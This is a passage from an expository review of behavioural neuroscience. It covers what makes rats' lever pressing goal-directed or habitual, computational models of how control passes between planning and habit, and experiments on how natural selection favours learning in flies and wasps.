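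Perez and Dickinson turned this idea into a mathematical model. Their simulated rat holds 20 periods of 20 seconds in memory, drops the oldest as each new one ends, and recalculates the correlation. The goal-directed strength g is a weighted average of the latest correlation and the earlier ones. The habit strength h changes after every press:

After a rewarded press: h ← h + α₊(1 − (h + g))

After an unrewarded press: h ← h − α₋(h + g)

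The learning rate α₊ is larger than α₋, because most presses earn nothing and h would otherwise never grow. The probability of a press in any second is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(I × g + h − C)))

where I is 1 if the rat values the food and 0 after a complete devaluation, and τ and C set how steeply pressing rises and at what total strength.

In an example with invented values, τ is 5, C is 0.5, and h is 0.4 for both rats, while g is 0.4 for the ratio rat and 0 for the interval rat. Before devaluation, p is 0.82 for the ratio rat and 0.38 for the interval rat. Devaluation reduces g to 0, which lowers the ratio rat's p to 0.38 and leaves the interval rat's p unchanged. Similarly, in the 1983 experiment, the ratio rats' pressing fell to about the interval rats' level. Perez and Dickinson decided to add the two strengths because of that result, so the model's agreement with it is not independent evidence.

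Fixed intervals provide a better test. Pressing and reward have about the same overall relation on fixed and random intervals, but a rat on a fixed interval presses little just after a pellet and speeds up as the next one comes due. Its pressing therefore keeps varying along with reward, however long it practises, so the model predicts that it will remain goal-directed. As predicted, DeRusso and colleagues found in 2010 that extended training produced habit on random intervals but not on fixed ones. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network*, which models behaviour as a network of linked responses, treats the contrast between fixed and variable intervals as a problem for correlation theories. It is a problem only for versions that measure the correlation over the whole session, because the correlation within a few minutes does differ between the two schedules.

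### Evidence against the correlation

Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) tested the theory more directly in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. The strength of this correlation did not predict whether rats pressed for the outcome. How often food was available and whether the interval was fixed or random seemed to matter more.

One explanation for the effect of frequent food is contiguity, or how closely rewards follow actions in time. A typical press comes about 15 seconds before the next pellet on a random interval of 15 seconds, but about a minute before it on a random interval of 60 seconds. A rat might find it easier to learn what pressing does when the delay is short. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* argues that contiguity could work through the correlation between the rates of pressing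 and reward, because pellets that closely follow presses make that relation less erratic. That would still not explain why Garr and colleagues found that a stronger correlation did not make rats on interval schedules more goal-directed.

Contiguity does not explain goal-directed control much better on ratio schedules. On a fixed ratio of 20, where every twentieth press earns a pellet, the average press is 9.5 presses away from the one that earns it, compared with 19 on a random ratio of 20. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, compared fixed and random ratios, expecting goal-directed control to grow with training and contiguity to affect its growth. The groups differed in contiguity early in training but ended up equally goal-directed. Their goal-directed control also appeared to grow with practice, whereas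 Perez and Dickinson's model predicts that it will decline as pressing becomes regular.

Some apparent evidence of goal-directed pressing on interval schedules may be misleading. Jonkman and colleagues found in 2010 that rats' pressing was still sensitive to devaluation after 20 sessions on an interval schedule. Perez and Dickinson suspect that the pressing was a habit, energised by the rats' excitement at being in a chamber where they had eaten, and that devaluing the food reduced this excitement. Giving the rats time in the chamber without food before the test made the devaluation effect significantly smaller.

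Dickinson and Dawson's experiment shows how this kind of excitement can make a habit look purposeful. Hungry rats pressed a lever for pellets and separately learned that one signal predicted pellets and another predicted sugar water. When the rats were thirsty, they pressed more during the sugar-water signal, although pressing had never produced sugar water.

Interval schedules, unlike ratio schedules, also make a press more likely to earn food after a pause. On a random interval of 30 seconds, a press made one second after the previous press has about a 3 per cent chance of earning a pellet. After a ten-second pause, the chance is about 28 per cent. Researchers have tried to separate this effect from the weak correlation by using a regulated-probability interval schedule, which sets the chance of reward for the next press according to how fast the rat has been pressing. Pausing then brings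 no advantage, but pressing faster still earns hardly any more food.

*A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (Pérez, Aitken and colleagues, 2018) found that rats on a regulated-probability interval schedule pressed about as fast as rats on a ratio schedule. This suggests that rats press slowly on ordinary interval schedules because pausing makes the next press more likely to be rewarded. But some other experiments found faster pressing on the ratio schedule even after removing this advantage of pausing. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* (2020) found that people responded faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules. They responded equally fast on two kinds of interval schedule that had the same correlation between response rate and reward rate but different chances of reward. These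 experiments measured response rates, which don't show whether people and rats respond to get the outcome.

### Free food and delayed food

Giving a rat free rewards changes ΔP. Hammond (1980) divided time into seconds and fixed the probability that the first press in any second would be rewarded. He then varied the probability of a free reward at the end of a second without a press. When the two probabilities were equal, so that ΔP was 0, the rats did not keep up the pressing they had learned earlier.

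Free food could reduce pressing regardless of its effect on contingency, so Balleine and Dickinson varied the type of free food in a 1998 experiment. Their rats pressed on a random-ratio 20 schedule, and free food then arrived with a probability of 0.05 in each second without a press. The rats pressed less when the free food matched the food they earned than when it differed.

A rat that has stopped pressing because reward ended can still know what pressing used to produce, so stopping all reward has a different effect from giving it whether or not the rat presses. Rescorla (1993) trained rats to make two responses for two different foods, then stopped rewarding one response until the rats quit making it. He later used a third food to get them to respond again. When he devalued one of the original foods, the response that had produced it fell by a similar amount whether or not that response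 had gone unrewarded.

Perez and Dickinson's model reproduces this because it can't calculate a correlation when its memory contains no rewards, so g stays at its last value while h falls. The model also predicts that pressing would become insensitive to devaluation after a long period of free food, but not after a period without food. When they wrote, they knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

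Delaying the food after a lever press leaves the rat in control of how much it gets, but makes the connection between pressing and food harder to detect. Urcelay and Jonkman reported in 2019 that rats trained for six days, with a pellet for every press, were goal-directed if the pellet came immediately and habitual if it came 20 seconds later. Six days is a short time to form a habit, and the rats that got delayed pellets may never have learned clearly what the lever did.

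In a second experiment, rats trained with the 20-second delay did not become habitual if, before each session, they spent time in the chamber with no lever or food. So rats can learn the connection between pressing the lever and getting pellets despite a 20-second delay. Perhaps this exposure made them less likely to attribute the pellets to the chamber.

Perez and Dickinson explain the effect of delay by their 20-second memory periods. If a pellet arrives 20 seconds after the press that earned it, the two always fall in different periods, and the correlation drops. With two-minute periods, five out of six such pellets would fall in the same period as their presses. Perez and Dickinson report that the length of the periods made little difference to simulated ratio and interval training, but it should matter much more when pellets are delayed. An account based on contiguity also predicts that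 delay will be harmful, so the effect of delay doesn't favour either theory.

### When a cue predicts the reward

In most of these experiments, the lever was available throughout long sessions. Everyday habits more often have a particular trigger. Bouton reviews a series of experiments in which he, Thrailkill and colleagues used a tone as the trigger. They rewarded rats for pressing a lever only during 30-second tones, on a random-interval 30-second schedule. The rats soon pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and rarely at other times.

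Rats trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions all pressed less after the experimenters gave them an aversion to the pellets. By the end of 66 sessions, a rat had made about 1,054 rewarded presses, nearly three times as many as the same laboratory had needed to produce a habit without a tone.

The researchers then lengthened the tone from 30 seconds to eight minutes, and extended training did produce habit. They noticed that the longer tone not only increased the time spent pressing but also always included at least one pellet. In about half of the 30-second tones, a rat could press throughout and get nothing.

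A further experiment tested whether this was the cause. All the tones lasted 30 seconds. One group of rats could earn a pellet in every tone and a second group in only half of them, but both groups had the same total number of rewarded presses. After devaluation, the first group kept pressing as before, while the second pressed less.

Neither the correlation between pressing and reward nor the amount of practice easily explains this difference. Both groups pressed and earned food mostly during the tones, so pressing and reward rose and fell together for both. If anything, the correlation was stronger for the rats that got food in every tone, which were the ones that formed the habit.

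Bouton's explanation draws on the Pearce-Hall model, a theory of how animals learn about signals, in which an animal attends to a signal for as long as what follows it is surprising. If reward counts as 1 and no reward as 0, a rat that gets food in every tone comes to expect a value near 1, and its surprise falls towards 0. A rat that gets food in a random half of the tones expects about 0.5, so the result of every tone differs from its expectation by about 0.5, and it keeps paying attention. Earlier experiments showed that rats and people keep orienting towards a visual signal that is followed by an outcome only half the time.

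Bouton extends this idea from the signal to the animal's own behaviour, suggesting that a rat whose reward is certain stops attending to its lever pressing, which then becomes a habit. The evidence for the change in attention is indirect, because the researchers varied how predictable the reward was and inferred the change from the devaluation test.

Random interval schedules readily produce habit even though the rat can't know which press will earn food. On Bouton's account, habit depends on whether food reliably comes at some point while a cue is present. The chamber itself can act as the cue, and every ordinary session includes pellets. Many human habits probably have equally dependable rewards, such as the nicotine in every cigarette.

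Ratio schedules can also produce habits when a salient cue signals the start of each trial. Vandaele and colleagues, in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, kept the lever out of the chamber between trials. When it appeared, the fifth press earned a reward and the lever withdrew. In several experiments, rats pressing for sucrose were habitual after five sessions. In another, rats were still sensitive to devaluation by satiety after 17 sessions, and the researchers advise caution about that devaluation method. In earlier work from the same laboratory, rats on a random ratio of 3 had needed eight weeks of training and exposure to alcohol to form a habit.

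Bouton and his colleagues repeated this procedure and compared it with one in which the lever stayed in the chamber and a tone signalled that the fifth press would be rewarded. With either cue, pressing was goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extended training, so the lever's appearance was not essential to this pattern.

They next used a tone of only six seconds and again rewarded one group in every tone and another in half of them. Both groups had the same number of rewarded tones. In one version, the half-rewarded group had extra unrewarded tones between the rewarded ones. In another, the tones were equally far apart for both groups, so rewards came further apart for the half-rewarded rats. In the combined data from both versions, habit developed only in rats that got food in every tone.

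When lever insertion was the cue, however, rats formed a habit whether they were rewarded on every trial or on half of them. Bouton suggests that lever insertion is so noticeable that unrewarded trials do little to weaken the expectation of food. Consistent with this, rats rewarded on half the trials pressed almost as fast as the others. But this explanation came after the result, and it makes the attention account harder to refute unless researchers can measure in advance how noticeable a cue is.

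*Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* proposes that a different kind of attention, attention to time, prevents habits from being expressed. Rats on a fixed interval must track time to know when food is due, and they tend to stay goal-directed even though the interval never changes. When the researchers added cues that helped rats on a 60-second fixed interval track time, the rats developed a habit. The researchers argue that the cues removed the need to attend to time but did not make reward more predictable. However, a cue that marks the passing of time may well make the pellet easier to predict from moment to moment, in which case the result would also fit Bouton's account.

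### Two actions for two foods

Rats are much more likely to remain goal-directed if they learn two actions that earn different foods. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats this way, and the rats were still sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) tested whether having two actions was the reason. One group of rats had two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for sugar solution, each on a random interval schedule. Another group had a single lever that earned one of these foods on the same kind of schedule, while the other food arrived at the same rate without any pressing.

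After 20 sessions, the experimenters devalued one food. The rats with two levers greatly reduced the response that had earned it, but the rats with one lever did not. The two-lever rats responded the same way when only one lever was present at the test, so the effect came from their training, not from having a choice during the test. All the rats had eaten both foods in the chamber, so a general loss of excitement about the chamber can't explain the difference. The result also makes it unlikely that interval schedules produce habit simply because they reward pausing, since pausing was rewarded on both levers.

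Perez and Dickinson explain the result by the rats' switching between levers about every ten seconds. While a rat works on the grain lever, it doesn't press the sugar lever and gets no sugar, and the reverse is true after it switches. For each lever, periods with both presses and food alternate with periods that have neither, so the correlation between presses and food stays high. Having to choose might also keep a rat's attention on what it is doing, which would fit Bouton's account.

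The correlation explanation also predicts that rats will become insensitive to devaluation if both levers produce the same food, because a rat gets that food whichever lever it works on, so pressing one lever hardly changes how much it receives. Holland (2004) gave two groups of rats extended interval training with two responses, and only the group with two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) trained rats to make two responses for one food, with a different signal for each. The responses became insensitive to devaluation, and each depended on its own signal. But the third experiment in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* did not fit the earlier finding that rats with two levers need more than one food to stay sensitive.

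Training with two different rewards does not always prevent habit. Bar Or and Klavir trained mice on two levers with two rewards, and after long practice the mice stopped adjusting to devaluation. Perez and Dickinson's explanation depends on frequent switching between levers, so animals that work for long stretches on one lever should get less protection against habit.

### How strong the evidence is

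| Training feature | Effect on control | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio schedule compared with interval schedule | Ratio favours goal-directed action | Strong for a freely available lever, with replications in several laboratories; a lever-insertion cue can produce habit on a ratio schedule |
| Stronger correlation between pressing and reward rates | Should favour goal-directed action | Disputed; it fits many schedule effects but failed a direct test on interval schedules |
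| More frequent food on interval schedules | Appears to favour goal-directed action | Limited; the reason is uncertain |
| Fixed interval compared with random interval | Fixed favours goal-directed action | Moderate; adding cues to time produced habit |
| Free food of the same kind as the earned food | Reduces pressing | Strong for the amount of pressing; its effect on later sensitivity to devaluation was untested in 2019 |
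| Reward delayed by 20 seconds | Favours habit | Limited; time in the empty chamber before each session prevented the effect |
| Food in every tone compared with half the tones | Every tone favours habit, half preserves goal-directed action | Moderate; repeated with long and short tones, but in one laboratory |
| Lever insertion as the cue | Produces habit even if only half the trials pay | Moderate for habit, from two laboratories; limited for the finding that half-rewarded trials make no difference |
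| Two actions for two different foods | Preserves goal-directed action | Strong in rats, with at least one exception in mice |
| Two actions for the same food | Usually allows habit | Moderate, with at least one conflicting result |

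## Why a learner would hand control to habit

An animal that always worked out the results of its actions would never keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wanted. Either habits have some advantage that makes up for such mistakes, or practice produces them whether or not they help. Theorists have proposed both explanations, and they disagree about what has to change before habit takes over.

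### Which estimate is more certain

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that an animal has a model-based and a model-free controller that each estimate how likely an action is to lead to food. In their model, the animal uses the estimate from whichever controller is more certain about that action. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds, so a rat that knows a lever delivers food half the time is taking a risk but isn't uncertain.

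Practice makes both controllers' estimates more certain, but at different speeds and to different limits. The model-based controller learns faster, because a single experience can change its estimate for every action that leads up to it. The model-free controller updates its values one step back at a time, so the stored value of pressing can't rise until the value of going to the food tray has risen. But looking ahead introduces errors, because an animal can't consider every possibility. These errors build up with each step, and practice doesn't remove them. Recalling a stored value takes almost no calculation and so adds almost no error.

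Neither controller's estimate ever becomes completely certain, because the task might change and old experience gradually becomes irrelevant. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the uncertainty is 2/n for the stored value and 1/n + 0.015 × (steps to the food) for the model-based estimate, where n is the number of past trials that are still relevant. Trials more than 50 trials old no longer count, so a rat that divides its time evenly between two levers has only 25 relevant trials on each.

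| Action | n | Steps to food | Model-based uncertainty | Model-free uncertainty | Controller in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, early in training | 10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.20 | Model-based |
| Lever press, after long training | 50 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Model-free |
| Going to the food tray, after long training | 50 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.04 | Model-based |
| Lever press, after long training on two levers | 25 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | Model-based |

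The full model gives the same pattern. The two-lever prediction fits the finding that rats with two actions for two foods usually stay goal-directed. The evidence about the food tray is weaker. In the experiment Daw and colleagues cite, visits to the tray were still sensitive to devaluation after long training, but the effect was significant only when the control rats were pooled with two groups that had brain lesions. The theory also depends heavily on the size of the errors in looking ahead, which Daw and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

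### When planning is worth the time

Rats that are still learning a T-shaped maze often pause at the junction and turn their heads from one arm to the other. They do this much less after long practice. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray point out in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) that Daw and colleagues' model doesn't predict this change. In the model, both controllers do their calculations before every choice, so a practised animal should take as long to decide as a beginner.

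Keramati and colleagues propose that an animal plans only when the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the time:

VPI > R̄ × τ

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the animal can expect to gain by learning an action's exact value. R̄ is the average reward it has been earning per second and τ is how many seconds planning takes, so it gives up R̄ × τ by stopping to plan. Learning an action's exact value helps only if it changes the choice, either because the apparent favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up or because another action turns out to be better than the favourite. The animal can judge how likely this is from the spread of its stored values, without planning first.

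In an invented example, a rat can press a left or a right lever. Its experience so far suggests three equally likely values for each, in pellets per press. The rat earns 0.05 pellets a second and takes half a second to plan, so it gives up 0.025 pellets each time it plans.

| Stage of training | Possible values, left | Possible values, right | VPI | Does the rat plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.067 | Yes |
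| Late | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0 | No |
| Late, with equally good levers | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.033 | Yes |

Early in training, the left lever looks better, with an average of 0.6. There is a one-in-three chance that the right lever is really worth 0.8, in which case the rat gains 0.2 by switching. The right lever's VPI is therefore 0.2/3, or about 0.067. (The left lever's VPI is the same, because it might be worth only 0.3.) Late in training, none of the possible values would make the rat switch, so planning would waste time. But if the levers are equally good, a small difference could still change the choice, and the rat goes on planning. In a chamber where it earned 0.2 pellets a second, the rat would miss out on 0.1 pellets while planning, so it would not plan even at the start.

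Keramati and colleagues simulated a devaluation experiment with this rule. After 40 training trials, devaluation immediately reduced the simulated animal's choice of the lever to chance level. After 240 trials, it had no immediate effect. The rule can't prevent this mistake, because the animal uses only its stored values to judge whether planning would help, and making the pellets sickening doesn't change those values. As the test went on without food, though, the average reward rate fell, so the simulated animal gave up less reward by taking time to plan, and it began planning again.

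The two theories make different predictions about a rat that can choose between two levers for different foods, one of which it likes much more. Daw and colleagues' theory predicts that the rat will remain goal-directed, while the cost-benefit rule predicts a habit, since the better lever is obvious. In 2011 Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this. They also admit that their rule assumes planning always reveals an action's true value. An animal that knows nothing about a new task would waste time planning when it could be trying things out.

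People do seem to find planning mentally demanding. In an experiment described in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018), participants' choices in a two-stage task showed almost no sign of planning when they had to remember two numbers at the same time. Disrupting part of the right prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses also made people rely more on model-free control. These results show that planning uses limited mental resources, but they don't show that people weigh the effort of planning against its benefit. The standard two-stage task is a poor test of that, because simulated players who planned more did not earn more.

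### Learning how much to plan

In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people adjust how much they plan to how useful planning is. The 140 students in their analysis played a game with two pairs of spaceships. Each trial offered one pair, in which one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. An alien on each planet gave out rewards that slowly changed. After a good reward on the red planet, a model-free player would favor only the ship they had just taken, while a model-based player would favor the red-planet ship in either pair.

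For the first 125 trials, one group saw the same pair as on the previous trial 80 per cent of the time, while the other saw the pairs alternate 80 per cent of the time. In simulations, planning tended to earn more when the pairs usually alternated, but made little difference when they usually repeated. Both groups then played another 125 trials with equal numbers of repetitions and alternations, without being told about the change. Any difference between the groups in these trials had to come from what they had learned earlier.

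Held and colleagues fitted a model in which a weight of 1 means fully model-based choice and 0 means fully model-free choice. The average weight was 0.79 in the alternation group and 0.67 in the repetition group, a modest but statistically significant difference. But when they checked directly how often people returned to a planet after a better or worse reward than expected, they found no reliable difference between the groups. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that people learn how much to plan, but the result depends on the fitted model. The students could also have treated the two ships to each planet as equivalent without thinking ahead.

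The repetition group was also more likely to choose the same ship again regardless of reward. Neither theory above explains this, because in both, habits depend on stored values.

### Repetition without value

Miller and colleagues' proposal, that a habit grows through repetition alone, does explain it. Let H be how strongly a situation predicts an action, from 0 to 1. Each time the animal performs the action in that situation, H changes by

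H ← H + α(1 − H)

where α is the speed of learning. The term 1 − H is the action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the situation predicted it. With invented values of 0.5 for H and 0.1 for α, ten repetitions raise H to 0.83. Reward doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only indirectly, because an animal tends to repeat what pays.

Until recently there was little evidence that brains use such a signal. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for it in mice that had to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning, in the tail of the striatum. Dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording. This response shrank as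 the mice learned the task, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, which made the same movement less predictable. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly affect it.

The researchers also triggered dopamine release there as mice made a particular choice. Over the session, the mice became more likely to make that choice when they heard the sound that went with it. Triggering it when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice neither sought nor avoided places where they received the stimulation. The signal therefore seems to strengthen the link between a sound and a movement without making the movement more attractive.

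Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a learner that used only action prediction errors, and it kept choosing at random because it was repeating its own random choices. A learner that used reward did master the task, and one that used both signals learned faster. In the combined model, the reward-based controller's influence on choices faded once rewards became predictable, leaving the repetition-based controller in control. The mice showed a similar change. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but it affected choices more and more once the mice were getting about 65 per cent of trials right.

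This is good evidence for the kind of teaching signal that value-free theories need, but weaker evidence that such a signal produces habits as the rat studies define them, since the main experiments did not include a devaluation test. The lever-press research also linked habit to a different region, the dorsolateral striatum. When Greenstreet and colleagues recorded from the back of that region, they did find responses to reward. The tail of the striatum also responds to threats, so its dopamine may have more than one function.

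Experiments on people also suggest that repetition has an effect of its own. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent responses became stronger habits, but the strength of these habits was only weakly related to value-based measures of habit. Different laboratory tests of habit may therefore measure different things. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports that repetition also weakened goal-directed control when people made a series of choices.

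### Mixtures of habit and planning

An animal need not choose between planning everything and planning nothing. It can look a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for whatever comes after that, as a chess player does when judging the position at the end of a short calculation. If it looks k steps ahead, the value of an action is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ

where each r is a reward it predicts, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and Q is the stored value of the situation and action it reaches after k steps. If k is 0, the choice is entirely model-free.

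Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested this in a game with three stages. Each choice usually led to one place and occasionally to another, and only one of the four final places held a reward. Suppose a player's first choice leads where it usually does, the second leads somewhere unusual, and the player finds the reward there. A player who planned the whole route would change the first choice next time, because the other option is more likely to lead to that final place. A player who planned only one step and then used a stored value would repeat the first choice, because it usually leads to the middle place from which the player just reached the reward.

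Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups used a mixture of full planning and one-step planning for their first choice, but the group with less time relied less on full planning. This fits the idea that planning takes time, though the groups were small. It may also help explain why time pressure had little effect in Rafei and colleagues' devaluation test, where people had to look only one step ahead to hold back from responding for an unwanted picture.

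*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that combines habit and planning at every moment. The model computes a habitual intention from what the agent senses and a goal-directed intention that also takes account of its goal. The agent acts on an average of the two, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance, so the less variable intention counts for more. In an invented example, a robot's habit is to go straight on and its goal lies 40 degrees to the right. If the variances are 100 for the habitual intention and 25 for the goal-directed one, the robot turns 32 degrees. After practice has reduced the habitual intention's variance to 4, it turns only about 5.5 degrees.

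Planning in this model also starts from habit. The agent searches for an intention that it predicts will lead to the goal, but the search penalises intentions far from what it would habitually do. *Simplicity versus adaptability*, an article from OIST, one of the institutes behind the work, explains that this narrows the options, so the agent can plan for a goal it has never trained on by combining behaviour it already knows. The evidence comes from a simulated robot in a maze, so it shows that such a system can work, but not that brains use one.

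Both this model and Daw and colleagues' theory give control to whatever is more certain, but they define certainty differently. Daw and colleagues mean certainty about how much reward an action will bring, whereas Han and colleagues mean how little the agent's intention varies. By Han and colleagues' definition, a rat that always turned left would have a very certain habit even if it had little idea what turning left was worth.

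### Long practice with changing outcomes

Suppose rats press a single lever daily for months while experimenters keep changing the flavour of the pellets, and each rat tastes the day's pellets before it starts. In one version of the experiment, some flavours are better than others but all are worth pressing for. In the other, some are so bitter that the rat is better off resting. The theories predict different results when the experimenters finally devalue the pellets.

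| Theory | What leads to habit | All flavours worth a press | Some flavours not worth a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about value | The stored value becomes the more certain estimate | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Cost and benefit of planning | Planning is unlikely to improve the choice by enough to repay the time | Habit | Goal-directed |
| Value-free repetition | The animal keeps doing the same thing in the same situation | Habit | Weaker habit, if the rat rests on bitter days |
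| Han and colleagues' mixture | The habitual intention becomes less variable | Habit | More goal-directed, if the rat's behaviour varies |

The first row assumes that the rat learns how quickly the pellets' value changes and discounts old experience accordingly. If only the last ten trials are relevant, the invented figures from earlier give uncertainties of 0.13 for planning and 0.20 for the stored value, however long the rat has practised. Bouton's attention account would probably also predict goal-directed pressing, because the reward would keep surprising the rat.

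The version in which every flavour is worth a press is the better test of the uncertainty theory, because the value keeps changing while the best action stays the same. To distinguish the cost-benefit rule from value-free repetition, experimenters could give some of the rats frequent extra food of another kind while keeping the number of presses equal across groups. The extra food would make time more valuable, so under the cost-benefit rule the rats that receive it should form a habit sooner. If only repetition matters, both groups should form the habit at the same rate. The final devaluation would have to use something unfamiliar, such as illness, because over the months a rat could learn a separate response to each flavour and appear to be planning.

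## When natural selection favours learning and planning over fixed responses

Theories about how a rat divides control between planning and habit assume the rat can already do both. Natural selection had to produce those abilities first, and an animal born with the right response wouldn't need them.

A fixed response can still vary with circumstances. In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, Kawecki gives the example of birds that begin courting as the days lengthen and migrate as the days shorten. This is plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different behaviour in response to cues. A bird doesn't have to learn what day length signals, because it inherits the response from ancestors that happened to have it and left more young as a result.

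Learning makes an animal's behaviour depend on its own experience, so the animal can respond well to things its ancestors never met, such as a lever in a laboratory. Planning also requires predicting the results of possible actions. A fly doesn't need to predict anything to learn to avoid a smell that came with a bitter taste. An environment may therefore favour learning over fixed responses without favouring planning, and animals that have evolved to learn faster may be no closer to planning than their ancestors.

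### Change between generations, regularity within them

If the same response is right in every generation, natural selection can make it innate, and having to learn it is only a disadvantage. Learning is also no help when conditions are completely unpredictable, because past experience is then no guide to the future. According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, the biologist David Stephens concluded in 1991 that learning is an advantage when conditions change between generations but are regular within each one.

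| | Regular within a lifetime | Unpredictable within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every generation | Fixed response | Fixed response that does best on average |
| Different between generations | Learning | No advantage in learning, because experience is no guide |

A calculation with invented numbers shows where the boundary lies. An animal makes T choices in its life between two foods, one nourishing and the other worthless, and the nourishing food stays the same throughout its life. An animal with a fixed preference is right in a share q of generations, so it earns qT on average. A learner loses c choices to sampling and earns T − c whichever food is the good one. Learning pays when

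T − c > qT, which is the same as q < 1 − c/T

With T = 20 and c = 4, the threshold is 0.8. If the same food is good in 70 per cent of generations, an animal with a fixed preference for it earns 14 on average and a learner earns 16. If the food is good in 90 per cent of generations, the animal with the fixed preference earns 18, more than the learner. An animal that makes only five such choices in its lifetime, and needs four of them to learn, does better with a fixed preference even if that preference is right only half the time.

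Learning also loses its advantage when conditions change too quickly. If the good food switches after every ten choices, the learner has to sample twice and earns 12. If it switches after every five, the learner earns only 4. At the extreme, each choice is an independent draw in which one food is good with probability 0.7. An animal that always chooses that food earns 14 on average over 20 choices. An animal that chooses whatever was good last time is right only when two draws in a row agree, which happens with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so it earns 11.6 on average.

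Selection for learning depends on whether the change is predictable, not on how often it happens. If the good food alternated strictly, an animal could do well with a fixed rule of switching every time. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know or readily learn from birth, notes that foraging birds prefer to move on after finding food rather than return to the same spot. This preference makes sense for a nectar feeder, because a flower it has just emptied needs time to refill.

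In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) say that most theorists agree on the importance of predictability and timescale, but that models differ in what they mean by change. Comparing living species is a weak test of these models, because researchers have to make assumptions about the conditions those species' ancestors faced. Breeding animals under controlled conditions avoids that problem.

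### Breeding flies that learn better

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept flies for 51 generations in conditions meant to favour learning. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes the procedure. Every generation, 150 flies from each of eight populations spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly on which they could lay eggs, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one dish also contained bitter quinine, and the flies laid hardly any eggs on it. The experimenters then put in fresh dishes without quinine, and replaced them again three hours later. They bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter, so flies that kept avoiding the other fruit left more offspring.

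The fruit that was made bitter alternated from one generation to the next. An inborn preference for orange would have been right only half the time, so q was 0.5, while the quinine reliably showed which fruit to avoid that day. Stephens expected learning to evolve under these conditions. Eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

At first, quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies consistently favoured the right fruit. This was not an inborn preference, because without quinine they divided their eggs between the fruits much as the controls did.

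The selected flies learned faster than the controls. They changed their choice after a single 45-minute exposure to a bitter fruit, whereas the controls needed three or five exposures, depending on the fruit. After seven exposures the two groups were equal. The selected flies also remembered for longer. They still avoided the fruit three hours after a series of five exposures, while the controls no longer showed any effect after two hours.

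The improvement carried over to apple and tomato, which the flies had never encountered. Kawecki reports that the flies were also better at learning to avoid an airborne smell that came with violent shaking. That task involves a different sense and a different kind of learning, because the shaking comes whatever the fly does, whereas a fly has to land on the jelly to taste the quinine. Selection on one narrow task had apparently improved a fairly general ability to learn from bad experiences. None of these tests required the flies to compare the consequences of different actions, so the results are not evidence of planning.

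Mery estimates that by generation 23, better learning would have given the selected flies a 15 per cent advantage over the controls under these conditions. The estimate uses the geometric mean because a lineage's growth multiplies from one generation to the next. The threshold of 0.8 came from ordinary averages, so this affects it too. Suppose a fixed preference multiplies a lineage's numbers by 20 in a good generation and by 5 in a bad one, while learning always multiplies them by 16. If one generation in five is bad, the fixed preference has the higher average, 17. But over five generations it multiplies the lineage's numbers by 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 5, or 800,000, while learning multiplies them by 16⁵, or about 1,050,000. When conditions change for a whole population at once, natural selection can therefore favour learning even if its ordinary average is lower.

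*Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes four lines of a parasitic wasp that evolved better learning within ten generations. The experimenters bred only from females that returned to the colour on which they had been trained to find hosts. Because they selected for learning alone, the trait could have spread even if it reduced the number of eggs a wasp laid. In the fly experiment, better learning could spread only if it led flies to lay enough eggs on the right fruit to offset any harm it did.

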